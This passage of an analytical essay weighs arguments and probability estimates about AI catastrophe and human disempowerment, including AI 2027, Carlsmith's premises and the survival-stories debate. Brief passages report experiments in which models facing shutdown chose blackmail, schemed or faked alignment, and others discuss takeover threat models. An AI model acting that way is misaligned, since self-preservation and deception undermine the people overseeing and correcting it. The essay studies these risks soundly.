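She concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Her position is between the modest claim and the bold one, and it is easy to overlook when people argue only about whether AI is dangerous.

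Warnings can also shift from one kind of catastrophe to another. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that severe disruption is a much weaker claim than extinction. People live in many places and can adapt, so someone who predicts extinction has to explain why every surviving group would die out. Permanent disempowerment needn't kill anyone, but it requires that people lose every realistic way of regaining influence.

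How much this matters depends on what the speaker wants people to do. The modest claim is probably enough to justify more safety research, which is cheap compared with the possible loss, but it is a much weaker basis for stopping AI development altogether. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such drastic measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Someone who recommends them therefore has to defend a claim about likelihood.

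### Moving between skill and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make a deeper objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that "intelligence" is a slippery concept and divide it into capability and power. Capability is roughly what a system can do, such as write a program or design a molecule. Power is the ability to change the world.

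This distinction is easy to miss under the well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. When Patel gave much the same definition in conversation, the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel accepted the point, and adds that by this definition nobody in history has been more intelligent than Stalin.

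A very common argument is that AI will be more intelligent than people and that the more intelligent side wins, but "intelligent" is ambiguous here. If it means skilled at tasks, tests give good evidence that AI will be more intelligent, but the claim that the more intelligent side wins still needs an argument. That claim is nearly true by definition if "intelligent" means able to get one's way, but tests of coding or mathematics don't establish that AI will be more intelligent in that sense.

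There is a good deal of evidence that skill doesn't always bring power. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American is more powerful because he can draw on other people's accumulated discoveries and on a society that lets him use them. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it.

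These examples are mostly about individuals, but a capable AI wouldn't have to work as one. A reader replied to Patel that thousands of nearly identical copies could work together, combining a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. Patel doesn't deny that AI could seek power, but he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. That would still leave people with the economic problems that Kulveit and his colleagues describe.

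Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Organisations decide whether to deploy a system, and laws and professional rules restrict what it may do. This is a strong objection to anyone who infers power directly from capability. But it relies on institutions continuing to enforce those limits, which the argument for gradual disempowerment gives reason to doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the limits should be external, so part of their answer is a recommendation that people still have to carry out.

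They have also faced a version of "how exactly?". When the *AI 2027* team, which wrote a detailed scenario of a rapid path to superintelligence, pressed them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, they declined. They said such forecasting makes sense only within the other side's worldview, and that human choices could lead to radically different futures. That may be a good reason, but their opponents give a similar one for not naming the weapon.

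### Forgetting what was already known

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, argues that a system that can carry out long, difficult projects must behave as if it pursues goals, and that such systems tend to remove whatever threatens those goals. One critic says this argument commits a fallacy he calls *diagnostic dilution*, which is replacing a specific piece of information with a vaguer one and drawing a conclusion from the vaguer one.

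Suppose you want to guess how many children a stranger has. The answer is certainly a whole number between zero and four billion, and more than 99.9% of those numbers are above a million. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the stranger probably has over a million children, because that reasoning ignores the fact that you are counting children.

In the critic's simplified version of MIRI's argument, an AI builds football stadiums. Building stadiums takes planning, so the AI is goal-directed. Goal-directed systems in general would eliminate threats, including people who might interfere, so the stadium builder would too. But this last step no longer depends on the AI building stadiums, which human companies do without eliminating anyone.

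A commenter answered that the shortcut goes badly wrong only if the specific case is unusual. Write *X* for "builds stadiums", *Y* for "is goal-directed" and *A* for "eliminates threats", and assume that every stadium builder is goal-directed. Then

P(A | Y) = P(X | Y) × P(A | X) + P(not X | Y) × P(A | Y and not X)

If 99% of goal-directed systems would eliminate threats but only 1% of stadium builders would, stadium builders can make up at most about 1% of goal-directed systems. The commenter thought that AI systems able to complete long projects were the standard case of goal-directed behaviour. The critic replied that any list of useful behaviours covers only a tiny share of all conceivable agents. Neither could settle the matter by counting, because there is no agreed population of possible AI systems.

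The stadium example also suits the critic's argument because a stadium is eventually finished. An AI that had to maximise a stadium's income forever would have more reason to acquire power. The critic allows that MIRI could fill the gap with a further premise, for example that an AI trained on long tasks will pick up the habits of goal-directed agents. Experiments by the AI company Anthropic give this some support. Models told to put their goal above all else fairly often chose blackmail when they faced shutdown. The critic considers this weak evidence because the models were practically told to behave that way. His objection identifies a premise that MIRI needs to defend, but it doesn't show that the premise is false.

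### When it is fair to fall back on the general claim

The chess player can be confident without saying exactly how the game will go because he could have stated his prediction beforehand, it rests on ratings rather than a story about the moves, and everyone knows what result would prove him wrong. A warning about AI that meets the same conditions deserves the same treatment. If someone says from the start that a scenario is one illustration of a broader danger, and gives separate evidence for that danger, a flaw in the scenario does little to weaken the warning. If the broader claim appears only after the scenario has failed, the critic can fairly ask what supported it before.

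People who give warnings usually don't say what would count against their warnings. Grace shows how they could by describing, for each gap in the argument, what the world might look like if the gap were real. In one of her examples, most demand is for systems that transform an input in a known way, with little demand for agents that try to bring about outcomes. Companies have since built and sold many AI agents, which counts against that reason for calm.

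The same condition applies to sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a technical breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because they expect AI's effects on society to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly. That would be an evasion if they said nothing more, but they have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions could be proved wrong well before anyone knows whether AI will take over the world.

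## Why is every detailed story improbable, and what does that show?

A detailed story about the future will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, even if its outcome is likely. A strong football team may have an 80% chance of beating a weak one, but anyone who also predicts the score, the scorers and the minute of each goal will nearly always be mistaken. So a scenario about AI may seem far-fetched to a reader only because it is so detailed.

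Suppose a story consists of the steps A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ. Applying the conjunction rule once for each step gives

P(story) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | all the earlier steps)

For example, ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, make a story with a probability of about 11%.

A *class of outcomes* is all the sequences of events that end in the same kind of result, such as humans permanently losing control. If the stories cover the whole class and no two of them can both come true, then

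P(class) = P(story 1) + P(story 2) + …

Extra detail makes each story less probable, but it doesn't make the class less probable. It only divides the class into more stories.

### Two stories that sound equally absurd

If an outcome has a 20% chance, spread evenly over 400 stories, each story has a probability of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If a second outcome has a 0.1% chance, spread evenly over 50 stories, each story has a probability of 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. The first outcome is 200 times as likely as the second, but a story about either will sound absurd, because hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50,000.

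A little more detail removes even that difference. If the author of the first story also picks one of 25 equally likely combinations of company and month, the 400 stories become 10,000, each with a probability of 0.002%. The two stories are now equally improbable, although the first outcome is still 200 times as likely as the second.

Detailed stories in which everything goes well are also improbable. In the first case, the other 80% might consist of 1,600 such stories with a probability of 0.05% each. A sceptic who rejects the disaster story for being so unlikely would have to reject all of these too, even though one of the 2,000 stories will come true.

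### The cost of each detail

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but often more convincing, as Yudkowsky argued in *Burdensome Details* (2007). Psychologists have found this error in experiments, and Yudkowsky worried that futurists could exploit it by surrounding a few well-supported claims with many unsupported ones.

His remedy is to measure the improbability of each detail in *bits*. One bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land the way someone called it, and an event with probability *p* has −log₂ *p* bits of surprise. In his example, a forecast about President Reagan, Reagan might or might not cut federal support to local governments, which is 1 bit. He seems very unlikely to support unwed mothers, which is 4 bits. A forecast that he will do both has 5 bits, a probability of 1 in 32. People go wrong by averaging the two claims, so that the plausible one makes up for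 the implausible one.

The bits add up in this simple way only if the two events are unrelated. One reader suggested that Reagan might support unwed mothers as part of a deal to get the spending cuts he wanted. Anyone who imagines that support should then already think the cuts likely, so the second detail adds less than 1 bit, and possibly none. A scenario is therefore much less improbable when its later events follow from the earlier ones than when it has the same number of unrelated surprises.

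Yudkowsky also advises readers to ask how anyone could know each detail. If a futurist describes a war that begins when China refuses to sign an arms-control agreement, a reader should ask why it would be China. Evidence that some country would refuse is not evidence that it would be China. He suggests thinking about an event happening "for any reason", which means considering the whole class.

This is good advice for someone who believes a story exactly as told, but most scenario writers don't ask readers to do that. A commenter named Richard pointed out that they usually mean that something similar to the story will happen. His example was *Frankenstein*, which has almost no chance of coming true as written but makes the danger of reckless experiments easy to grasp. But he also noted that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the claim.

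### How much surprise an unlikely outcome needs

No story can be more probable than the class it belongs to. If an outcome has a 0.1% chance of happening, every story that ends in it must contain at least log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of surprise, about as much as ten coin flips that all come up heads. The author can decide where to put the surprise but can't get rid of it:

| How the story distributes its surprise | Probability of the story |
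|---|---|
| 3 steps with a 10% chance each | 0.1% |
| 10 steps with a 50% chance each | 0.098% |
| 66 steps with a 90% chance each | 0.096% |

A reader would object to the first story in three places. In the second, each step could easily have gone the other way, but none looks strange. In the third, every step is what a sensible person would expect, so a reader might not notice that the whole story is about as unlikely as the other two.

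In Nautilus' *How to Build a Probability Microscope*, the statistician David Steinsaltz explains the mathematical finding that rare events tend to happen in the least unlikely way available, often through several slightly odd steps. In a typical model of ageing, for example, most people who live to an extreme age have stayed unusually healthy by chance, while far fewer have declined at the normal rate and kept escaping death. Steinsaltz adds that people often underestimate the chance of an unusual event because they consider only the most ordinary-looking ways it could happen. A writer who keeps the world normal until a single very unlikely event at the end may be making this mistake. But applying this mathematics requires a formula for how unlikely each route is, and nobody has one for politics.

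The commenter who gave anything like his own story of disempowerment a 0.1% chance found that it sounded like science fiction. The ten bits explain why, since a story he considered that unlikely more or less had to sound strange. If he had written a version with no surprises, either he had skipped the unlikely steps or his estimate was too low. The strangeness of his story is therefore no further evidence against it, because the 0.1% already accounts for it.

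A story about a likely outcome contains plenty of surprise as well, but most of it comes from choosing one route among many. The two outcomes from the earlier example show the difference:

| | 20% outcome, 400 stories | 0.1% outcome, 50 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise that the outcome happens at all | 2.3 bits | 10.0 bits |
| Surprise that it happens by this route | 8.6 bits | 5.6 bits |
| Total for one story | 11.0 bits | 15.6 bits |

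A reader sees only a story's total improbability, which comes partly from replaceable details and partly from the outcome itself. One way to separate the two is to take an unlikely step and ask whether something else could have done the same job. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a replaceable detail on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). He and his colleagues forced themselves to name the goals their fictional AI would develop, although he recalled giving those particular goals a probability of only 10% or 20%. If an AI with any of a dozen other goals would also have seized power, that low figure is no objection to the warning. But if the story only works when every government ignores a public alarm, and no other step could replace that one, the outcome itself is improbable.

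### From one story to the whole class

In principle, anyone can work out the probability of a class from a single story:

P(class) = P(story) / share

Here the share is the fraction of the class's probability that belongs to this story. If the story has a probability of 0.05%, the class has a probability of 20% when the share is 1 in 400, and 0.1% when the share is one half. The story's probability alone shows only that the class is at least that likely.

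The share is hard to estimate because it depends on all the stories nobody has written. Statisticians have a method for a related problem, estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. In its simplest form, the estimate is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. In the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), a speaker described how I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while working on the German Enigma code. It works for words drawn repeatedly from the same book, but we can't sample possible futures that way because only one of them happens.

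Simulations are the nearest substitute. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has run a four-hour table-top exercise more than 30 times, with players acting out the development of very advanced AI. According to its *About Us* page, every run was different, but most ended with someone building superintelligence. If we count 30 runs, Good and Turing's formula puts the chance that the next run will also be new at 30/30, so another new story is almost certain and the stories so far cover very little of what could happen. However, the share of runs that end in superintelligence is not an estimate of its probability from today, because the results depend on the players and the rules, and the runs begin after a company has already built a superhuman programmer.

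A story can also change a reader's estimate of the class by revealing a route that the reader had missed. Nick Tarleton made this point under Yudkowsky's essay, using its example of a forecast that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Suppose that a Soviet invasion of Poland was the only likely cause and that no forecaster would have thought of it unprompted. Forecasters who read about the invasion would have learned something, and could reasonably give a higher figure than those who hadn't. They should also raise their estimate of a break in relations for any reason to at least the same level. By this standard, an informed reader would learn almost nothing from a tenth story about an engineered plague, but might learn a good deal from a first story about pension funds.

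### The most likely story and the median forecast

A writer who chooses the most likely event at every step will produce a story in which too little happens. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a world in which each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. In any given month the best guess is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who goes month by month would leave such events out altogether. Over three years, the story with no such event has a probability of

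0.97³⁶ ≈ 33%

A story with exactly one event, in a month the author picks, has a probability of about 1%. The quiet story is therefore by far the best single guess, but it has a 67% chance of being wrong. In hindsight, Lifland thought the team should probably have included more wild events, though he knew critics would then have attacked each one as unlikely.

Max Harms of MIRI, writing in a personal capacity, made the same complaint in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* when the scenario came out in April 2025. He admired the scenario but called it "unrealistically smooth". The real world, he wrote, would bring tariffs on computer chips, a war or a criminal chief executive. Adding a few such events would make the story as weird as real life, but its details would be less realistic because those exact events probably wouldn't happen.

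Harms also noticed that surprises don't cancel out. A breakthrough in hardware could speed AI up, but a war or strict regulation could slow it down by much more. The most likely date therefore comes before the *median*, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining 43% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Builders make a similar mistake when they add up how long each stage should take and leave no time for problems.

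*AI 2027* has a gap of this kind between its date and its forecasters' medians. When it was published, 2027 was still lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median had moved to 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario" and admitted that changing the date would have been annoying.

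Harms predicted that people would look back on the story and call it too fast, and he wished the authors had warned of this more prominently. Within a year, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted doomsday. His median forecast for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the team objected that the articles made the change look larger by comparing his old most likely year with newer medians (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, January 2026). The forecasts have since moved earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development.

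### Choosing where to set a story

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares faced these problems when they wrote a story of human extinction for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain on the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, that they set the story as close to the present as possible, although they don't know whether the danger will come soon. A later setting would have forced them to invent years of technology and politics. Each invented detail would have been another chance to be wrong and would have distracted readers from the argument.

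Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real future to be much stranger than their story. They imagine describing social media and obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never listened to a radio or seen a refrigerator. A true account would need so much explanation, and contain so many odd details, that those listeners would find it less believable than an invented one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

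Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways the story could have started differently. Researchers might give AI a proper long-term memory. Progress might stall for a decade until someone finds a better algorithm. Or AI might spread slowly through the economy, with people patching problems as they appear, until one day the AI systems could push humans aside by acting together. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, and that the outcome is predictable because almost all the paths lead to it.

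But that last claim is about the whole class, and the stories can't establish it. If each had a probability of 0.05%, a hundred of them would show only that the chance of ruin is at least 5%. An optimist could show the same about a good outcome with a hundred happy stories. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their case has to rest on the general arguments in the first part of their book. Their position is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, but only barely, because they also hope a vivid story will make the danger feel more real, and the essay is largely about why readers should distrust that feeling.

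### When the lack of a good story is evidence

Some sceptics go further and argue that if AI were really likely to cause a catastrophe, somebody would have written a convincing account of how. Some years before *AI 2027* appeared, someone asked Christiano why there were so few concrete stories. He wasn't sure, but he made several guesses. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people write something vaguer. It isn't obvious what a story is for, and most researchers have other projects that excite them more. Stories are slow and difficult to write, and any story written in a reasonable time will contain something that a reader with the right background can see is wrong. Christiano thought this very demoralising, especially for authors who expect others to use the mistake against their whole view. And many of the people most interested in the future expect AI to improve so quickly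 that there is little to narrate.

These reasons apply even if a catastrophe is likely, so the shortage of stories was poor evidence that one was unlikely. Lifland and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* partly because they thought it was crazy that nobody else had written such a story, and they have since offered $2,500 for high-quality alternatives.

A failed search for a story is better evidence, but how much better depends on the search. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that some outcome is a serious possibility or that it is almost out of the question. A long search by capable people might produce a convincing story 90% of the time in the first case and 30% of the time in the second. If that search fails, the reader's confidence that the outcome is a serious possibility should fall from 50% to

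0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%

A lazy search might succeed only 20% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. If it fails, the same calculation gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 47%, so the reader has learned almost nothing. (These numbers are made up, but the difference between the two searches doesn't depend on the exact figures.)

The *AI 2027* team tried to write a story in which people survive even if making AI safe takes much longer than a pause of two or three months. Lifland told AXRP that they worked on it for a while but couldn't write anything that seemed realistic, because a long delay required governments to behave in ways the team found implausible. He thought this was worth knowing. It is some evidence that such an ending is unlikely, since the writers knew the subject, wanted to succeed and could identify the step they couldn't make realistic. But they were a small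 group with similar views about governments, so people who expect more from diplomacy should give their failure less weight.

Yudkowsky and Soares invite anyone who doubts their story to write an optimistic one in equal detail. In their experience, such stories make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. This is weaker evidence than Lifland's, because they judge these stories by assumptions that the other side disputes.

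Experienced professionals have also failed to imagine things that then happened. Cristian deRitis (2025) reminded his fellow risk managers that most of them had not imagined the financial crisis of 2008 or the pandemic shutdown of 2020. Many institutions also failed to anticipate the rapid rise in interest rates in 2022, despite having a long history of monetary policy to learn from. He advises that anyone who can easily explain why a scenario won't happen should think harder about how it could. That advice is sensible for a bank that has barely looked, but if people followed it without limit, no failed search for a way the scenario could happen would ever count as evidence against it. At some point they have to decide that they have looked hard enough. A search deserves more trust if people who expect the outcome took part, and if the attempts kept failing at the same step for reasons that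 both a sceptic and a believer can check.

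## Can the risk be found by multiplying the steps of an argument?

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a whole class of outcomes by replacing the story with a short chain of general premises that don't specify a company, month or weapon. The forecaster multiplies the conditional probabilities of these premises, as for the steps of a story. If the premises are broad enough, nearly every story in the class should satisfy them.

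Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. At the time, he worked for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

| Premise (by 2070) | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
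| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
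| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the reduction comes from the two premises at 40%. Carlsmith expected perfect alignment to be very hard, but thought that training AI systems against visible power-seeking might help a lot and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before release. He also thought that $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, was far short of disempowering everyone.

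He treated the numbers as rough. Low values for every premise gave a result of about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He called the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

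These figures are from 2021, and Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022. Companies now sell AI agents, and some forecasters expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, so a reader today has good reason to give the first two premises much higher probabilities than he did. Even if both were certain, his other four figures would multiply to about 10%, so most of the dispute is about what happens once such systems exist.

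When Carlsmith left for Anthropic in November 2025, he still put the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than the median person there. The researchers at MIRI are far more pessimistic. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, they think smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade.

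### How a chain can force a low answer

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% for all six. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures his chance of passing the last two was 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this example to describe three errors:

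- People fail to update on the earlier steps. A world in which Trump has won four stages is one in which he is a much better candidate than Silver had supposed, so the later stages should look easier. It is hard to adjust far enough when the early victories are only imagined.
- People leave out other routes to the same outcome, so that a step looks necessary when it isn't.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can push the product towards zero by adding steps.

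The markets' figure required probabilities of about 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky pointed out how overconfident those numbers would have sounded to anyone who had not seen the markets.

Silver's failure is only one case, and events given a 2% chance should sometimes happen. Yudkowsky granted that a low initial estimate might not have been crazy. His more extreme example was Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had multiplied about thirty probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman answered that he had made each figure conditional on the earlier ones, and had left out other routes to success because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

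The person who reposted the exchange thought Kaufman had probably still made the first error. By Kaufman's figures, the freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody developed a way to revive people. Working through all thirty numbers this way would be daunting.

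Soares raised the same objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, the product tends towards (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and both versions came to about 5%. Soares noticed that 5% lies between 1.6% and 12.5%, and worried that the method had largely produced the answer. This is only a reason for suspicion, since many honest estimates would also fall in that range. The agreement between Carlsmith's two versions doesn't remove the suspicion, because he deliberately kept them consistent.

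Soares's own estimates are better evidence that the number of steps affects the result. He got a 77% chance of catastrophe with three premises and 69% with six, although he was watching for the error and made both estimates for the same set of comments.

### When a long chain really is improbable

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the correct result, however many steps there are, if every step is necessary and every probability takes full account of the earlier steps. Carlsmith's example was a prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying gives this prediction a tiny probability, and the number of stages is no reason to reject that result.

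A critic who accuses a forecaster of the multiple-stage fallacy has to say where the forecaster went wrong and how: by including a step that isn't necessary, by estimating a later step's probability without taking the earlier steps into account, or by choosing a middling probability only out of caution. Otherwise, an inventor whose scheme needs ten lucky breaks could use the same label to dismiss every sceptic who multiplies the probabilities.

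In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith doubted that scenarios outside his premises contained more than half of the risk. He also thought that some of his uncertainties, such as how hard alignment is and how soon advanced AI will arrive, were largely unrelated. Where a hidden factor links several steps, he suggested making it a premise. In the Trump case, a forecaster could first estimate how likely it was that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, then estimate his chance of winning the nomination if he was and if he wasn't.

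### Many routes to disaster, few to safety

Soares had a more basic complaint, which was that Carlsmith had made disaster depend on a chain of events while survival needed only one link to break. To show how the reverse would feel, he supposed that humanity would survive only with at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes

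0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 22.5%

for survival, and so 77.5% for disaster. Soares said these were not his own numbers.

Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. That makes a large difference. If they would still survive 30% of the time when at least one was missing, the chance of survival would be

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 ≈ 46%.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, later set out his own case and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argued that nearly every path leads to disaster, and rejected the idea that humanity would have to be unlucky to end up there. In his view, survival requires about fifteen separate things to go right. For example, a leading organisation has to have a workable plan for using AI to prevent later disasters, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to see every lethal problem far enough ahead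 to solve it. The organisation's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, while keeping its discoveries from leaking to less careful rivals.

Soares acknowledged that his own objection applied to his list of requirements for survival, since a society that meets one requirement is more likely to meet the others. General competence could help humanity meet many of them together, just as a common cause can make several safeguards fail together. He said that no list of problems could therefore push his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He remained pessimistic because he thought governments had handled Covid badly.

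A reader called titotal objected that the list left out the premise that an early AI which escaped control would certainly defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. He said that in Go, only a year passed between an AI's first win against a professional and a professional's last win against the best AI. His answer is an argument for the premise, but it has the same weakness as the chess analogy, so it can't justify treating the premise as certain.

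The multiple-stage fallacy can also occur in reverse when an argument counts routes to disaster, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A cautious reader who is reluctant to give any route less than 10% would instead get 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

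### Four stories in which humanity survives

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask the sceptic to do the explaining. Someone who expects humanity to survive extremely powerful AI, or never to face it, must think that at least one of these four things will happen:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
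- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a goal.

The three philosophers find a difficulty in each story. The large amount of money and talent going into AI makes a plateau less likely. For a ban to last, every country would have to give up the benefits of AI. AI systems may compete with people for resources. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful.

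Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so its chance of destruction is the product of the four failure rates, each given that the earlier stories have failed:

| Chance that each survival story succeeds | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 5% | 81% |

The table has 32% where the paper gives 24%, because 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. Cappelen and his coauthors argue that the difficulties make it unreasonable to give every story a 90% chance, and that the risk is probably at least 5%. Even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus happens would need to give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75% of succeeding if neither does, to keep the risk below 5%.

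This figure is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. It covers the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith's covers the period to 2070. Its definition of destruction also includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. A world in which AI governs but leaves people free in their private lives counts as survival, although many who fear gradual disempowerment would call it a disaster.

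Mathematically, this is still a chain that ends in disaster, like Carlsmith's, but its different questions can reverse the effect of a reader's caution. Someone who distrusts all specific claims about the future will give low probabilities to Carlsmith's premises and conclude that the risk is tiny. The same person will doubt that humanity will ban AI or learn to control it, and conclude from the survival stories that the risk is large.

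### The critics in *Philosophy of AI*

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published several replies to the paper, most of them about one of the four stories or whether there should be more.

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc argues that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but this alone doesn't show that they will wipe out humanity. He wants a concrete mechanism by which conflict would lead to destruction. He also finds some of the evidence for misalignment too mild to support the conclusion. In one example, a language model asked a needless question before doing some algebra.

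In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that countries deter one another because their powers are comparable, which may not be true of people and a superintelligent AI. They also cite newer experiments in which AI systems schemed, pretended to be aligned and attempted blackmail. They stress that they never claimed alignment would almost certainly fail. Still, the total risk depends heavily on how one answers Svarc. If each of the other stories has a 50% chance, raising the chance of alignment from 50% to 90% cuts the risk from 6.25% to 1.25%.

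Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that rapid automation could cause enough unrest to bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery and a ban in Europe would leave the United States and China free to continue. The best precedent they found for a ban is in New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

Leonard Dung objects to the method itself. He points out that aligned AI systems might restrain misaligned ones, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the four stories. There may be other stories that nobody has thought of, so the calculation gives only an upper bound on the risk. For example, a fifth story with a 20% chance of success would reduce 6.25% to 5%. Cappelen and his coauthors accept the point in principle and are willing to add a fifth story, but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by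 much. They compare themselves to a host who lists the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, knowing that the friend could have some other reason but probably won't.

The comparison makes their list seem more reliable than it is. Hosts know why guests stay away because they have given and attended many parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of superintelligence.

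Kate Vredenburgh worries about harms that build up slowly and leave people alive but badly off. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their long time frame can include slow harms, but admit that their definition of existential risk leaves out lasting low welfare.

### Why the division into steps needs a defence

Suppose a reader has no idea about any of this and answers 50% to every question. The reader's estimate then depends entirely on who wrote the questions:

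| How the question is divided | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Six things must all happen for disaster (Carlsmith's main version) | 1.6% |
| Four survival stories must all fail (Cappelen and colleagues) | 6.25% |
| Three things must all happen for disaster (Carlsmith's short version) | 12.5% |
| Three things must all happen for survival (Soares's example) | 87.5% |

Whoever chooses which side's argument to split into steps, and how many steps to use, therefore largely determines the result for anyone who answers cautiously. Better-informed readers can resist this effect, but Soares's two totals suggest they may not resist it completely.

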